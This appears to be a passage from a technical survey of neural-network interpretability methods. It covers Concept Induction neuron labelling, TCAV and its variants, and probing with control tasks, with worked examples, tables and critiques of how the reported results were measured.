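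The rates also depend on the pictures. The researchers paid people to fill in missing labels for 1,050 ADE20K photographs, then measured the rates again. The non-target rate was significantly lower on these photographs than on the web images in 72 of 132 combinations of label and threshold. For "cross_walk" it was higher at the stricter thresholds. Above two fifths of the maximum, for example, it was 9.8% on the photographs and 1.5% on the web images.

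Combining neurons worked better than relying on one. Neuron 22, labelled "skyscraper", was active on 99% of skyscraper pictures and 55% of others. Neurons 22, 26, 54 and 63 were all active on 81% of skyscraper pictures and 13% of others. This agrees with Fong and Vedaldi's finding that several units usually represent a concept better than the best single unit.

### The comparison with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4

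Dalal and colleagues also labelled the same neurons with CLIP-Dissect, using its default list of 20,000 common English words, and with the language model GPT-4. They gave GPT-4 the object labels of the positive images and of a few negative ones, and asked which objects or general scenario set the positives apart. They then ran the same tests on all the labels.

They also tested whether the layer as a whole carried information about each concept that a method had suggested. For each concept, they trained two classifiers to detect it from all 64 activations, one with a linear boundary and one with a curved boundary.

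| | Concept Induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct validated labels, as reported | 19 | 5 | 12 |
| Distinct validated labels, recounted | 18 | 5 | 14 |
| Neurons with a validated label | 19 | 8 | 25 |
| Concepts given to the classifiers | 69 | 22 | 21 |
| Mean accuracy, linear boundary | 91.5% | 91.6% | 87.6% |
| Mean accuracy, curved boundary | 91.5% | 92.6% | 88.9% |

The recount is based on the published results for each neuron. The 19 labels for Concept Induction include "skyscraper" twice. The reported count for GPT-4 omits two labels because each failed for one neuron, although both passed for other neurons.

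The evidence is mixed for the researchers' conclusion that Concept Induction is superior in both the number of good concepts and their relevance to the layer. Concept Induction produced the most varied labels, and many of them, such as "teapot, saucepan", are more specific than GPT-4's, which often repeat the network's output classes ("Kitchen", "Bathroom"). But GPT-4 gave a validated label to more neurons.

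The classifiers' accuracies also do not show whether Concept Induction or CLIP-Dissect is better. Dalal and colleagues point out that the 22 best concepts from Concept Induction average 96.0% with a linear boundary, against 91.6% for CLIP-Dissect's 22. This compares the best third of one list with the whole of another, and selecting concepts this way after the test would raise any list's average. Moreover, the accuracies measure how well a concept can be detected from the whole layer, not from the labelled neuron. A linear classifier detected "paper towels" with 92% accuracy, although the neuron with that label did not respond to any of its target images.

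The three methods differed in their vocabularies and in the information they had about the images, as well as in how they searched. Concept Induction had two million classes and human labels for the objects in each photograph. CLIP-Dissect had one hundredth as many words and no labels, and GPT-4 had the labels but no fixed vocabulary. A fair test of logical search would give each method the same vocabulary and the same information about the images.

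The tests also cannot show whether a narrow label or a broad one fits better. GPT-4 labelled neuron 1 "Street Scene", and it was active on 92.1% of the pictures for that label and 29.9% of the others. These rates are almost the same as for "cross_walk", and both labels passed every test. The non-target pictures that activated neuron 1 included roads with cars and fire hydrants, so it may respond to streets in general. Testing it on pictures of streets without crosswalks would help show which label fits better.

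The researchers also prefer Concept Induction because CLIP and GPT-4 are themselves opaque. With ECII, a person can check exactly which positive images a label covers and which negatives it excludes. This makes the choice of label easier to inspect, but it does not make the label more accurate or guarantee that people find it clearer. In a study that Barua reports in *Concept Induction Using LLMs*, people found GPT-4's concepts easier to understand than those from logical systems.

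None of these tests measures how a neuron affects the classification. To find out, the researchers could look at the weights from neuron 1 to the ten class scores, as Mu and Andreas did for their units, or set the neuron to zero and see whether any predictions change.

### A second set of scenes

The group has since automated the procedure and repeated it on classifiers trained on different targets, with comparable results (Ereshi Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler, 2025, *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*).

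In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Ereshi Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (March 2026) applied the method to a different architecture, InceptionV3, trained on ten kinds of scene from the SUN2012 collection. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of these passed the Mann–Whitney test. They compare the 32 with 19 for ADE20K, but the 19 is a count of distinct labels, not neurons. SUN2012 had 32 neurons with confirmed labels and 24 distinct labels, compared with 20 neurons and 19 labels for ADE20K.

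The procedure thus transfers to another network and dataset, but its main weakness remains, since 18 of the 32 neurons with confirmed labels were active on more than half of the non-target images. "Crosswalk" was again among the most selective labels, with activation on 81% of target images and 23% of non-target images. Six neurons received the label "snowy_mountain", which is nearly the name of one of the ten output classes, so these labels add little to the class names.

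### Measured textures and edges instead of objects

All of these experiments described images by the objects in them. Dalal and colleagues had acknowledged in 2023 that a neuron might respond instead to lines, round shapes, contrast or colour. Object labels cannot express such properties.

In November 2026, Dalal, Das and Ereshi Akkamahadevi used measurements in place of objects in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*. They studied classifiers of crops, weeds, plant diseases and flowers. Earlier work had shown that some of these classifiers do well on patches of 20 × 20 pixels that contain mostly background. On WeedCrop, a dataset with two classes, the networks classified 91% of such patches correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Dalal et al. investigated what the hidden units respond to in these patches.

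A program measured 338 properties of each patch, grouped into 13 families. Tamura features, for instance, describe how coarse, contrasting and directional a texture looks, and Gabor filters respond to patterns of a certain scale and orientation. The researchers divided the range of each measurement into intervals and made each interval a class in an ontology. A class expression could then pick out, for example, the patches with a certain Gabor measurement between 0.105 and 0.150.

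They examined five datasets, four network architectures, three depths and five patch positions, with 50 units per layer. For each unit and family, DL-Learner searched for up to 60 seconds for an expression that separated strong activations from weak ones. The researchers then tested the expression on held-out patches. The unit had to be significantly more active on patches that satisfied the expression, and the difference had to be at least medium in size, as measured by Cliff's delta. This is the probability that a random patch satisfying the expression activates the unit more than a random patch that does not, minus the probability of the reverse. The cut-off of 0.33 corresponds to about 67% against 33% if there are no ties.

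This is a better test than the 80% rule because it uses activations on both kinds of patch. Of 105,000 combinations of unit and family, 48,013 yielded a testable expression, and 13,164 passed (27.4% of those tested, or 12.5% of all combinations).

The share of tested pairs that passed fell with depth, from an average of 40.2% in the middle layers to 26.9% further on and 12.0% in the deep layers. Part of this fall may come from the study's design, because the researchers tested only the families that a language model, Claude Sonnet, suggested for each layer.

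| Family | Middle | Middle to deep | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge statistics | 64.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Gabor filters | 60.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Tamura texture | 55.2% | 46.6% | 33.6% |
| Chebyshev–Fourier | 54.4% | 33.8% | 18.0% |
| Object statistics | not tested | not tested | 8.5% |

The two most successful families of features raise the average for the middle layers because they count only there. But Tamura and Chebyshev–Fourier features, which appear at all three depths, also became steadily less successful with depth. Simple visual measurements therefore seem to describe middle layers better than deep ones, which fits Bau and colleagues' finding that object detectors become more common with depth.

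The researchers also compared these results with how well the networks classified the background patches.

| Dataset | Patch accuracy above chance (percentage points) | Tested pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 41.1 | 29.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 20.2 | 22.0% |
| Cassava | 13.6 | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 7.8 | 40.5% |
| Oxford-102 Flowers | 0.7 | 28.0% |

The two columns show no clear relationship. Networks trained on the sugarcane images depended only moderately on background but had the most units that the measurements could describe. Five datasets are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but there is little reason to expect a strong one. A unit may respond reliably to a coarse texture while the later layers give it no weight, and a network may depend on background features that none of the 338 measurements captures. Dalal and colleagues make no causal claim, and propose altering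 or removing the features to see whether the predictions change.

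## What do concept activation vectors measure?

A unit may respond reliably to a concept without affecting the class score, and a concept is often spread over many units. Kim and colleagues' method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), addresses both problems by measuring how a class score changes along a direction in activation space instead of with a single unit.

### From example pictures to a TCAV score

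Suppose an investigator wants to know how stripes relate to a network's "zebra" score. TCAV takes six steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things.
2. Collect random pictures for comparison.
3. Pass both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and record the activations. In a convolutional layer, each picture's stack of maps becomes one long list of numbers, with 100,352 entries for the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50.
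4. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. It learns weights w and a constant b such that w · z + b is positive for most striped pictures and negative for most others, where z stands for the activations.
5. Take the *normal* to the classifier's boundary, which is the direction at right angles to it. This is w scaled to length 1, and it points towards the striped side. It is the *concept activation vector* (CAV), v.
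6. For each of many zebra pictures, compute how fast the zebra score would change if the activations moved along v. The *TCAV score* is the share of these pictures for which the zebra score would rise.

The rate of change in step 6 is a *directional derivative*. For a picture x of class k, with hₖ for the part of the head that computes the score of class k, it is

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [hₖ(z + εv) − hₖ(z)] / ε = ∇hₖ(z) · v

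The gradient ∇hₖ(z) lists how fast the class score rises with each activation. If Xₖ is the set of pictures of class k, then

TCAV score = |{x in Xₖ : S(x) > 0}| / |Xₖ|

A score of 0.9 for stripes means that a tiny step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score, even if only slightly, in 90% of zebra pictures. It does not mean that stripes account for 90% of the zebra score, or that the classifier would stop labelling 90% of the pictures as zebras if the stripes were removed.

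The score also behaves oddly when the head is linear. The gradient is then the same for every picture, so every picture gives the same derivative, as Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*. In the toy network, where the zebra score is u₁ + u₂ + 2u₃, the gradient is always (1, 1, 2, 0). A perfect CAV for grass, (0, 0, 0, 1), gives a derivative of 0, and so a TCAV score of 0, the same as for a concept that counts against zebras. But if a few of the grass pictures show horses, the CAV may tilt slightly towards the horse unit, to about (0, 0, 0.01, 1). The derivative is then 0.02, and the TCAV score jumps to 1. ResNet-50 has the same problem if the investigator chooses the layer after the averaging step.

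### A small turn can halve the score

With a nonlinear head, the gradients differ between pictures. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and four zebra pictures have the gradients in the table. One set of random pictures gives the CAV (0.8, 0.6), and another gives (0.6, 0.8), about 16° away.

| Picture | Gradient | Derivative along (0.8, 0.6) | Derivative along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
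| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 4 | (1, −1.2) | 0.08 | −0.36 |
| **TCAV score** | | **1.0** | **0.5** |

Under the first CAV, stripes appear to favour "zebra" in every picture. The second CAV gives a score of 0.5, which people usually read as no consistent effect. Pictures 3 and 4 cause the whole difference, although their derivatives are small under the first CAV. The average derivative falls from 0.42 to 0.21 but stays positive, so the interpretation would have changed less with a measure that took the size of the derivatives into account.

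### Telling a concept from noise

Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless direction. In one layer of GoogLeNet, for instance, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the score did not differ significantly from 0.5.

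Pfau and colleagues found this test far too lenient. They paired concepts with classes that seemed unrelated, colours with aprons and textures with great white sharks, and the t-test gave a significant result in every layer they tried. They think the test underestimates how much the scores of meaningless vectors vary.

They eliminated the false positives by making two changes and correcting for multiple tests. The first change is a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the concept pictures, trains CAVs on the shuffled labels, and counts how often such a CAV gives a score at least as far from 0.5 as the real CAV's score. The second replaces the derivative with the change in the class probability after a step of fixed length along the CAV. The permutation test alone was not enough. For sharks, before the correction, it still gave 60% false positives with the derivative, compared with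 13% with the fixed step. These results count as false positives only if the network ignores texture in sharks, which nobody has verified.

Pfau and colleagues also checked the derivative against a real change to the image. They trained a network on slides of lymph tissue in which the cancerous samples had extra contrast, then altered the contrast of test slides by 3% and recorded how much each prediction changed. For pairs of slides, the fixed step correctly identified the one whose prediction changed more 83% to 92% of the time, depending on the layer. The derivative was correct 45% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So even for a barely visible change, the derivative may be a poor guide to how much a single prediction will change.

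A *relative CAV* compares a concept with related concepts instead of random pictures. Similar concepts, such as brown and black hair, tend to have similar ordinary CAVs because both differ from random pictures in much the same way. Kim and colleagues therefore also train the classifier to separate one concept from another, or striped pictures from a mixture of dotted and meshed ones. In the second case, the CAV points towards stripes and away from dots and meshes. A high score then shows that stripes count towards "zebra" more than dots and meshes do, but comparing stripes with other patterns may give a different score.

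### The original evidence

Kim and colleagues first applied TCAV to two widely used classifiers, GoogLeNet and InceptionV3. In their results, red was important for "fire engine", stripes for "zebra" and arms for "dumbbell". The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", which suggests a bias in the training images. These results are plausible, but nobody knew independently what the networks used to classify images.

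In the caption experiment, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures with printed captions. For one network, the caption always matched the picture, and for the others, a random word replaced the correct one in a fixed share of the pictures. Each network's results on pictures without captions then provided an approximate ground truth for what it had relied on.

The TCAV scores agreed with this test. All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the image, and the image concept had the higher score in each. For cucumbers, the networks trained with less reliable captions did better on pictures without captions, and their TCAV scores for the image concept were also higher. This is good evidence that TCAV can rank two very different concepts, but weaker evidence that it can rank concepts that resemble each other or usually occur together.

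The heat-map test used two of these networks and two kinds of map, and its 50 participants did little better than guessing. The two kinds of map never both conveyed the right answer. The participants saw no TCAV scores, so the experiment does not show that people would have understood those better.

Kim and colleagues also studied a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) using photographs of the retina. For grade 4, the signs doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that points to a higher grade also had a fairly high score. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and a doctor they consulted said she would want it to give that sign less weight. The TCAV score suggested a reason for the error, but the researchers did not change the network to test this explanation.

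### Why more pictures may not steady the score

The TCAV score depends on which random pictures the investigator uses. To quantify this effect, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, keep the concept pictures fixed, draw N random pictures, and define the CAV's variance as the sum of the variances of its entries. Under mild assumptions, this variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The derivative for any one picture is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, and its variance also falls as 1/N.

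The TCAV score may not converge in the same way, because it depends only on the signs of the derivatives. Suppose the CAV in the two-dimensional example approaches (0.8, 0.6) as N grows. A picture with the gradient (0.6, −0.8) has a derivative of exactly 0 along this direction. Errors in the CAV will make that derivative slightly positive or slightly negative, and its sign remains random however small the errors become.

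When a picture's derivative is close to zero, its sign does become stable as more random pictures are used, but slowly. If the errors in the CAV's entries are independent and each entry has a standard error of 0.15, the derivative of 0.08 for picture 4 has a standard error of 0.23. Putting that derivative two standard errors above zero would require about 34 times as many random pictures.

Wenkmann and Garreau tested this on ResNet-50 with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted", using 10 to 300 random pictures. The CAV's variance fell as predicted, but the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off. They found the same pattern in models for text and tabular data.

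Averaging the scores of s CAVs, each trained with a separate set of random pictures, reduces the variance of the score roughly by a factor of s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend several runs of modest size for a stable score, and a single run with as many pictures as possible for a stable CAV. The stability of the CAV itself matters when someone wants to use it to steer a network or remove a bias.

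### Replacing the yes-or-no vote

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, May 2026) changes how much each picture contributes to the TCAV score. In ordinary TCAV, a picture contributes 1 if its derivative S(x) is positive and 0 otherwise. In α-TCAV, it contributes Φ(αS(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at zero. A picture with a derivative near zero then contributes about 0.5. The number α sets the steepness of the curve. A very large α brings back ordinary TCAV, while an α near 0 makes every picture contribute about 0.5.

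Schnoor and colleagues recommend setting α = 1/τ separately for each image, where τ is the standard error of the image's derivative. The squared standard error is τ² = ∇hₖ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇hₖ(z), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the CAV. If the errors are normally distributed and positive and negative effects were equally plausible beforehand, the vote Φ(S(x)/τ) is the probability that the true derivative is positive.

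In the two-dimensional example, with a standard error of 0.15 for each entry, the smoothed votes are 1.00, 1.00, 0.83 and 0.63 along the first CAV, and 1.00, 1.00, 0.17 and 0.06 along the second. Turning the CAV therefore lowers the score from 0.87 to 0.56, a smaller drop than the one from 1.0 to 0.5 without smoothing.

This approach casts doubt on dividing the pictures among many CAVs. Each CAV is then trained on fewer pictures and is noisier, which pulls the average vote towards 0.5. Suppose that with a CAV trained on all the pictures, the derivative for some zebra image would average two standard errors above zero, so the vote would be positive 98% of the time. With a quarter of the pictures, the standard error doubles, the derivative averages only one standard error above zero, and the vote is positive 84% of the time. Averaging four such votes makes the result vary less, but its average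 is still 84%.

Schnoor and colleagues instead train one CAV on all the pictures and replace its yes-or-no results with values from a smooth curve. A flatter version of this curve gives the same average as s separate CAVs and, under their assumptions, no larger variance. In tests with ten attributes and ten bird species, it had the lowest variance of the four methods they compared, and the ranking of the concepts hardly changed. With yes-or-no results, there is still good reason to average over several runs, as Wenkmann and Garreau advise. Smoothing makes the extra runs unnecessary but requires an estimate of the CAV's covariance.

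A score may be stable even if the CAV points in the wrong direction. In the bird pictures, some attributes are more common in certain species, so a CAV for such an attribute may partly point towards those species. Schnoor and colleagues built a second reference direction that gave each species equal weight, and its scores were sometimes quite different from those of the first. For some of the smoothed methods, the error against the balanced reference grew slightly with more pictures, because the CAV was converging to a different direction.

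### Layers, entangled concepts and location

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, tested three ways a CAV may represent something other than the concept it is named after. They used photographs and Elements, a synthetic dataset of simple shapes with controlled colours, textures and positions.

The first problem is that CAVs from different layers are not equivalent. Two CAVs would be equivalent if a step along the earlier layer's CAV changed the later layer's activations in the same way as a step along the later layer's CAV. Nicolson and colleagues proved that this is possible only if the part of the network between the layers computes a linear function plus a function that is periodic along the earlier CAV, which is unlikely in a trained network.

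In one Elements network, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" when measured in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although a classifier could detect shapes from either layer with over 93% accuracy. In a ResNet-50, stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in the penultimate layer but seemed to have no effect in earlier ones. Direct contradictions between layers were fairly rare. Across the concepts and classes Nicolson and colleagues tested, an average of 92% of layers agreed on the direction of the effect in Elements and 93% in ResNet-50. But in 23% of the Elements cases and 14% of the ResNet-50 cases, a quarter or more of the layers disagreed with the rest. They recommend testing several layers, so that a conclusion does not depend on an arbitrary choice of layer.

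CAVs can also mix concepts that occur together. In one version of Elements, only triangles could be red, though they could also be other colours. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more similar, and "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which does not depend on colour. The network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test pictures, and Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the high score is misleading. However, the correct answers show only that the network did not need red to identify striped triangles. Red could still have raised the class score, which is what TCAV measures.

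A CAV can also mix concepts that exclude each other. Each shape in Elements has a single colour, and the CAV for "red" pointed partly away from "blue" and "green", so a step along it means "more red, less blue and less green". To detect such mixtures, Nicolson and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between every pair of CAVs and check whether the similar pairs should be similar.

The third problem is that a CAV can depend on where the concept appears in the examples. A convolutional layer keeps a separate activation for each position, so if all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the CAV may represent "striped on the left". To check for this, an investigator can rearrange the CAV into the grid of the original maps and compute its length at each position. A CAV for stripes anywhere should have similar lengths throughout. Nicolson and colleagues also used this dependence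 to show that a network distinguished between stripes on the left and stripes on the right. For a class of striped triangles on the left, CAVs for "striped left" had high scores, while those for "striped right" often did no better than CAVs made from random pictures.

Nicolson and colleagues applied these checks to a network for detecting melanoma, using signs that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. With random skin pictures for comparison, the classifiers behind the CAVs were only 50% to 65% accurate. With pictures that lacked the sign, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%, but the CAVs for opposite signs were often the most similar to each other. They shared the same comparison pictures, so each CAV may have reflected those pictures as much as the sign itself. (The choice of probe dataset also affects methods other than TCAV.) The TCAV scores looked reasonable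 and agreed across layers, but Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of CAVs for the medical signs was fit to interpret.

### The classifier's normal or the difference of means

All these results depend on the CAV pointing in the direction in which the concept changes the activations, but the normal of a good classifier may point in a different direction. Suppose one unit has activation p = s + b and another has q = b, where s is 1 for striped pictures and 0 for others, and b is brightness. Adding stripes to a picture raises p by 1 and leaves q unchanged, so the true concept direction is (1, 0). But the best classifier computes p − q, which cancels the brightness and recovers s exactly, so its normal points along (1, −1).

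If the class score is p + 2q, stripes raise it by 1. The derivative along the true stripe direction is 1, so the TCAV score should be 1. The CAV is the classifier's normal, scaled to length 1. The derivative along it is (1 − 2)/√2 ≈ −0.71, so the TCAV score is 0. The derivative along the CAV therefore has the wrong sign, even though the classifier detects stripes perfectly.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call brightness a *distractor* in cases like this. A classifier uses distractors to separate the two sets of pictures better. To avoid this, Pahde and colleagues look for the direction that best predicts the activations from the concept label, instead of the label from the activations. For a concept that is either present or absent, the solution is the mean activation of the concept pictures minus the mean of the others. They call this a pattern-based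 CAV, or PatternCAV. In the example, if striped and other pictures are equally bright on average, the difference of means is (1, 0), which is the correct direction.

They experimented with pairs of images that were identical except for one concept, so they could measure the true change in the activations. In one test, they added a printed timestamp to pictures of skin lesions. The difference of means was closer to the true change in all 13 convolutional layers of the network they studied, while the classifier was better at telling the two sets of pictures apart. In another test, they drew ten kinds of bird, each of which the network could recognise from only one body part, so TCAV scores for that part should be far from 0.5. The scores were as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks with the difference of means, but in only one with classifier normals.

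The choice of how to compute the CAV also affected attempts to correct a network. Pahde and colleagues retrained the skin-lesion network with a penalty for responding along the timestamp's CAV. The timestamp's share of the importance in the network's heat maps fell from 62% to 26% with the difference of means, but only to 54% with the best classifier normal. They still suggest using the classifier to detect whether a concept is present.

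The difference of means also has a weakness, because it includes every way the two sets of pictures differ. If the striped pictures in the example are also brighter by 1 on average, the difference of means becomes (2, 1). With a class score of p − 3q, stripes still raise the score by 1, but the derivative along (2, 1) is negative. The classifier's normal, (1, −1), happens to give the right sign here. So the difference of means is the better choice when the concept pictures match the others in everything but the concept, which is hard to arrange with photographs.

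Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) arrived at nearly the same formula in *FastCAV* while looking for a faster method. Their CAV points from the mean of all the pictures to the mean of the concept pictures. With n₁ random pictures and n₂ concept pictures, this is n₁/(n₁ + n₂) times the difference of means, so FastCAV and PatternCAV have the same direction. Averaging needs no training, and FastCAV was on average 46 times as fast as a support vector machine (SVM), the usual linear classifier, across the networks compared.

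Schmalwasser and colleagues present FastCAV as a replacement for the SVM, while Pahde and colleagues stress how far the two methods' directions can diverge. They can both be right, because FastCAV matches the SVM's direction under certain assumptions, including that activations vary equally in all directions within each set of pictures. Distractors break this assumption. In the example, brightness makes p and q rise and fall together.

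For ResNet-50, Schmalwasser and colleagues found the following averages:

| | FastCAV | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Time per CAV | 1.1 seconds | 135 seconds |
| Accuracy at detecting the concept | 89% | 87% |
| Cosine between CAVs from different random pictures | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The cosine between the two methods' CAVs was 0.84 on average, an angle of about 33°. This is twice the rotation that halved the score in the two-dimensional example, although the effect in a real network depends on its gradients. In Schmalwasser and colleagues' GoogLeNet examples, the two methods led to similar conclusions. For example, both ranked polka dots and stripes above zigzags for "ladybug". FastCAV's scores varied less between runs in most cases.

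### When one direction is not enough

Using a CAV means assuming that a concept changes the activations in roughly the same direction in every picture. Pfau and colleagues found a case where this assumption fails. They replaced the surfaces of clothes in small pictures with textures such as spirals and zigzags, and compared the activations before and after. In most layers, the change varied so much between pictures that no single direction could describe it, and methods based on CAVs did not work in those layers.

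*Concept Activation Regions* (2022), by Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar, drops the assumption that a flat boundary can separate a concept's examples from other pictures. It represents a concept as a region of activation space, found with a kernel SVM, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries. For example, a region can include two clusters of striped pictures that have other pictures between them, which no single flat boundary could separate from the rest. Crabbé and van der Schaar report that regions capture the distribution of concepts better than CAVs do, and that the resulting explanations agree better with human annotations.

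Regions take longer to compute than CAVs. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the time grows quadratically with the number of random pictures for regions, but linearly for CAVs. A curved boundary also has no single normal, so the direction towards the concept can differ from one picture to the next.

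## How are these methods related to probing?

The classifier that TCAV trains to separate striped pictures from random ones is a linear probe, and a concept activation region is a probe with a curved boundary. Researchers have trained probes since 2015, mostly on language models, and have found several ways an accurate probe can mislead. Most of these findings also apply to image classifiers.

### Linear classifier probes

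Alain and Bengio trained a probe at each layer of an image network to predict the picture's class from that layer's activations z. The probe computes softmax(Wz + b), where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points.

For ResNet-50, they averaged each activation map into one number to keep the probes small. The probe's error on ImageNet pictures fell from 99% at the input to 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. Later blocks have more maps, which gives their probes more inputs, but this explains only part of the fall. Across six blocks that all have 1,024 maps, the error still fell from 77% to 51%.

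A linear probe measures both whether information is present in a layer and how easily a linear classifier can use it. A probe can therefore do better on a later layer, even though that layer cannot contain more information about the picture than the layer before it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the same file as raw digits. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the photograph.

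A probe can also succeed on an untrained network. In classifying handwritten digits, a probe on the raw pixels had an error of 8%, and a probe on the random layers of such a network had an error of 2%. An investigator therefore has to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network before attributing the probe's success to training.

### Probes for grammar and meaning

Similar research on language began slightly earlier. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to 2015, when Arne Köhn and Abhijeet Gupta's group separately trained classifiers on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. The classifiers predicted grammatical and semantic properties of the words. By 2016, others were probing translation systems to find out how much grammar the systems had learned without explicit rules.

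Language researchers used probes to look for properties that the model had no output for, such as whether a word is a noun. Alain and Bengio used probes to predict the network's own classes, though they pointed out that any labels would work. A probe for "striped" in a network that outputs "zebra" is like the language researchers' probes, because the network has no output for "striped".

A probe's score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the network and its training data, so a score like the 87.8 in Belinkov's example means little without a comparison. Researchers have compared probes with a baseline that always guesses the most common label, with the same probe on a randomised network, and with a separate model trained only to predict the property.

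### What each method fixes and what it fits

A linear probe for "striped" and the classifier behind a CAV both compute w · z + b. A probing study reports how often the sign of this sum is right on new pictures, which shows whether stripes can be decoded from z. TCAV instead keeps the direction of w and reports how often a class score would rise if z moved in that direction, which shows whether the class score is sensitive to it.

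A TCAV study needs both the probe's accuracy and the TCAV score. If the probe is hardly better than guessing, as some were in Nicolson and colleagues' melanoma network, its direction has little to do with the concept, even if the TCAV score is stable.

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count CAVs as probes. They distinguish research that starts from a concept and looks for the matching part of a network from research that starts from a part and looks for its role. The methods described so far differ in this respect and in what they adjust to fit the data:

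| Method | Fixed beforehand | Fitted or searched for | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | layer, concept | a weight for every activation | accuracy on new pictures |
| TCAV | layer, concept, class | a weight for every activation | share of the class's pictures whose score would rise along the weights |
| Net2Vec | layer, concept | a weight for every unit | IoU or accuracy on new pictures, and the weights |
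| Network Dissection | unit, vocabulary | the best single concept | the concept and its IoU |
| Compositional explanations | unit, vocabulary | a formula of several concepts | the formula and its IoU |
| Concept Induction | unit, ontology | a class expression | the expression, its coverage, and activation rates on new pictures |

In these terms, Network Dissection tests one coordinate of the activation space at a time, with the activation threshold in place of b.

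Methods that start from a unit can overfit even though they have no weights to train, because some of their many candidate labels will fit the pictures that activate the unit most strongly by chance. This may be why some of Concept Induction's labels failed on new pictures despite their high coverage.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Probes have the same problem, because a flexible probe can learn a task by itself instead of revealing what the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, a language model that represents each word in its context, for 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they built a *control task* by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "cat" might always count as a verb and "run" as an adjective. A probe has to memorise these labels word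 by word because they follow no rule of grammar.

The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels. But the large nonlinear probe can learn nearly any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer restored much of the selectivity and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, a popular way to limit a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs during training, did not reliably help.

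Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from making individual words easier to recognise.

Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to apply control tasks beyond single words. Pictures, unlike words, rarely repeat. If every picture gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new pictures, so the control accuracy on them is always about 50%. On the training pictures, the control is too easy, because a linear classifier with d inputs can almost always fit any labelling of d + 1 pictures. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 100,352 activations, so a CAV trained there will perfectly separate almost any two sets of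 a few hundred pictures, and only its accuracy on new pictures is informative.

A better control for images gives the same random label to all pictures of a class, so that the class plays the part of the word. Suppose a probe dataset has 1,000 test pictures from 20 classes, and stripes are common in half of the classes and rare in the others. A coin toss decides each class's control label. The probes might then perform as follows:

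| Layer | "Striped" right | Control label right | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 880 (88%) | 620 (62%) | 26 |
| Last | 940 (94%) | 920 (92%) | 2 |

The probe is more accurate on the last layer than on the middle layer, but a last-layer probe does nearly as well on a control task with meaningless labels, because the network has made the classes easy to tell apart. The probe may have learned "zebra, tiger or deckchair" instead of "striped", so the middle layer gives better evidence of stripes. Even a linear probe can be unselective in this way, because the layer itself makes the control task easy.

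However, low selectivity does not show that the concept is missing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74% accuracy on a control task, so it looked like the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone.

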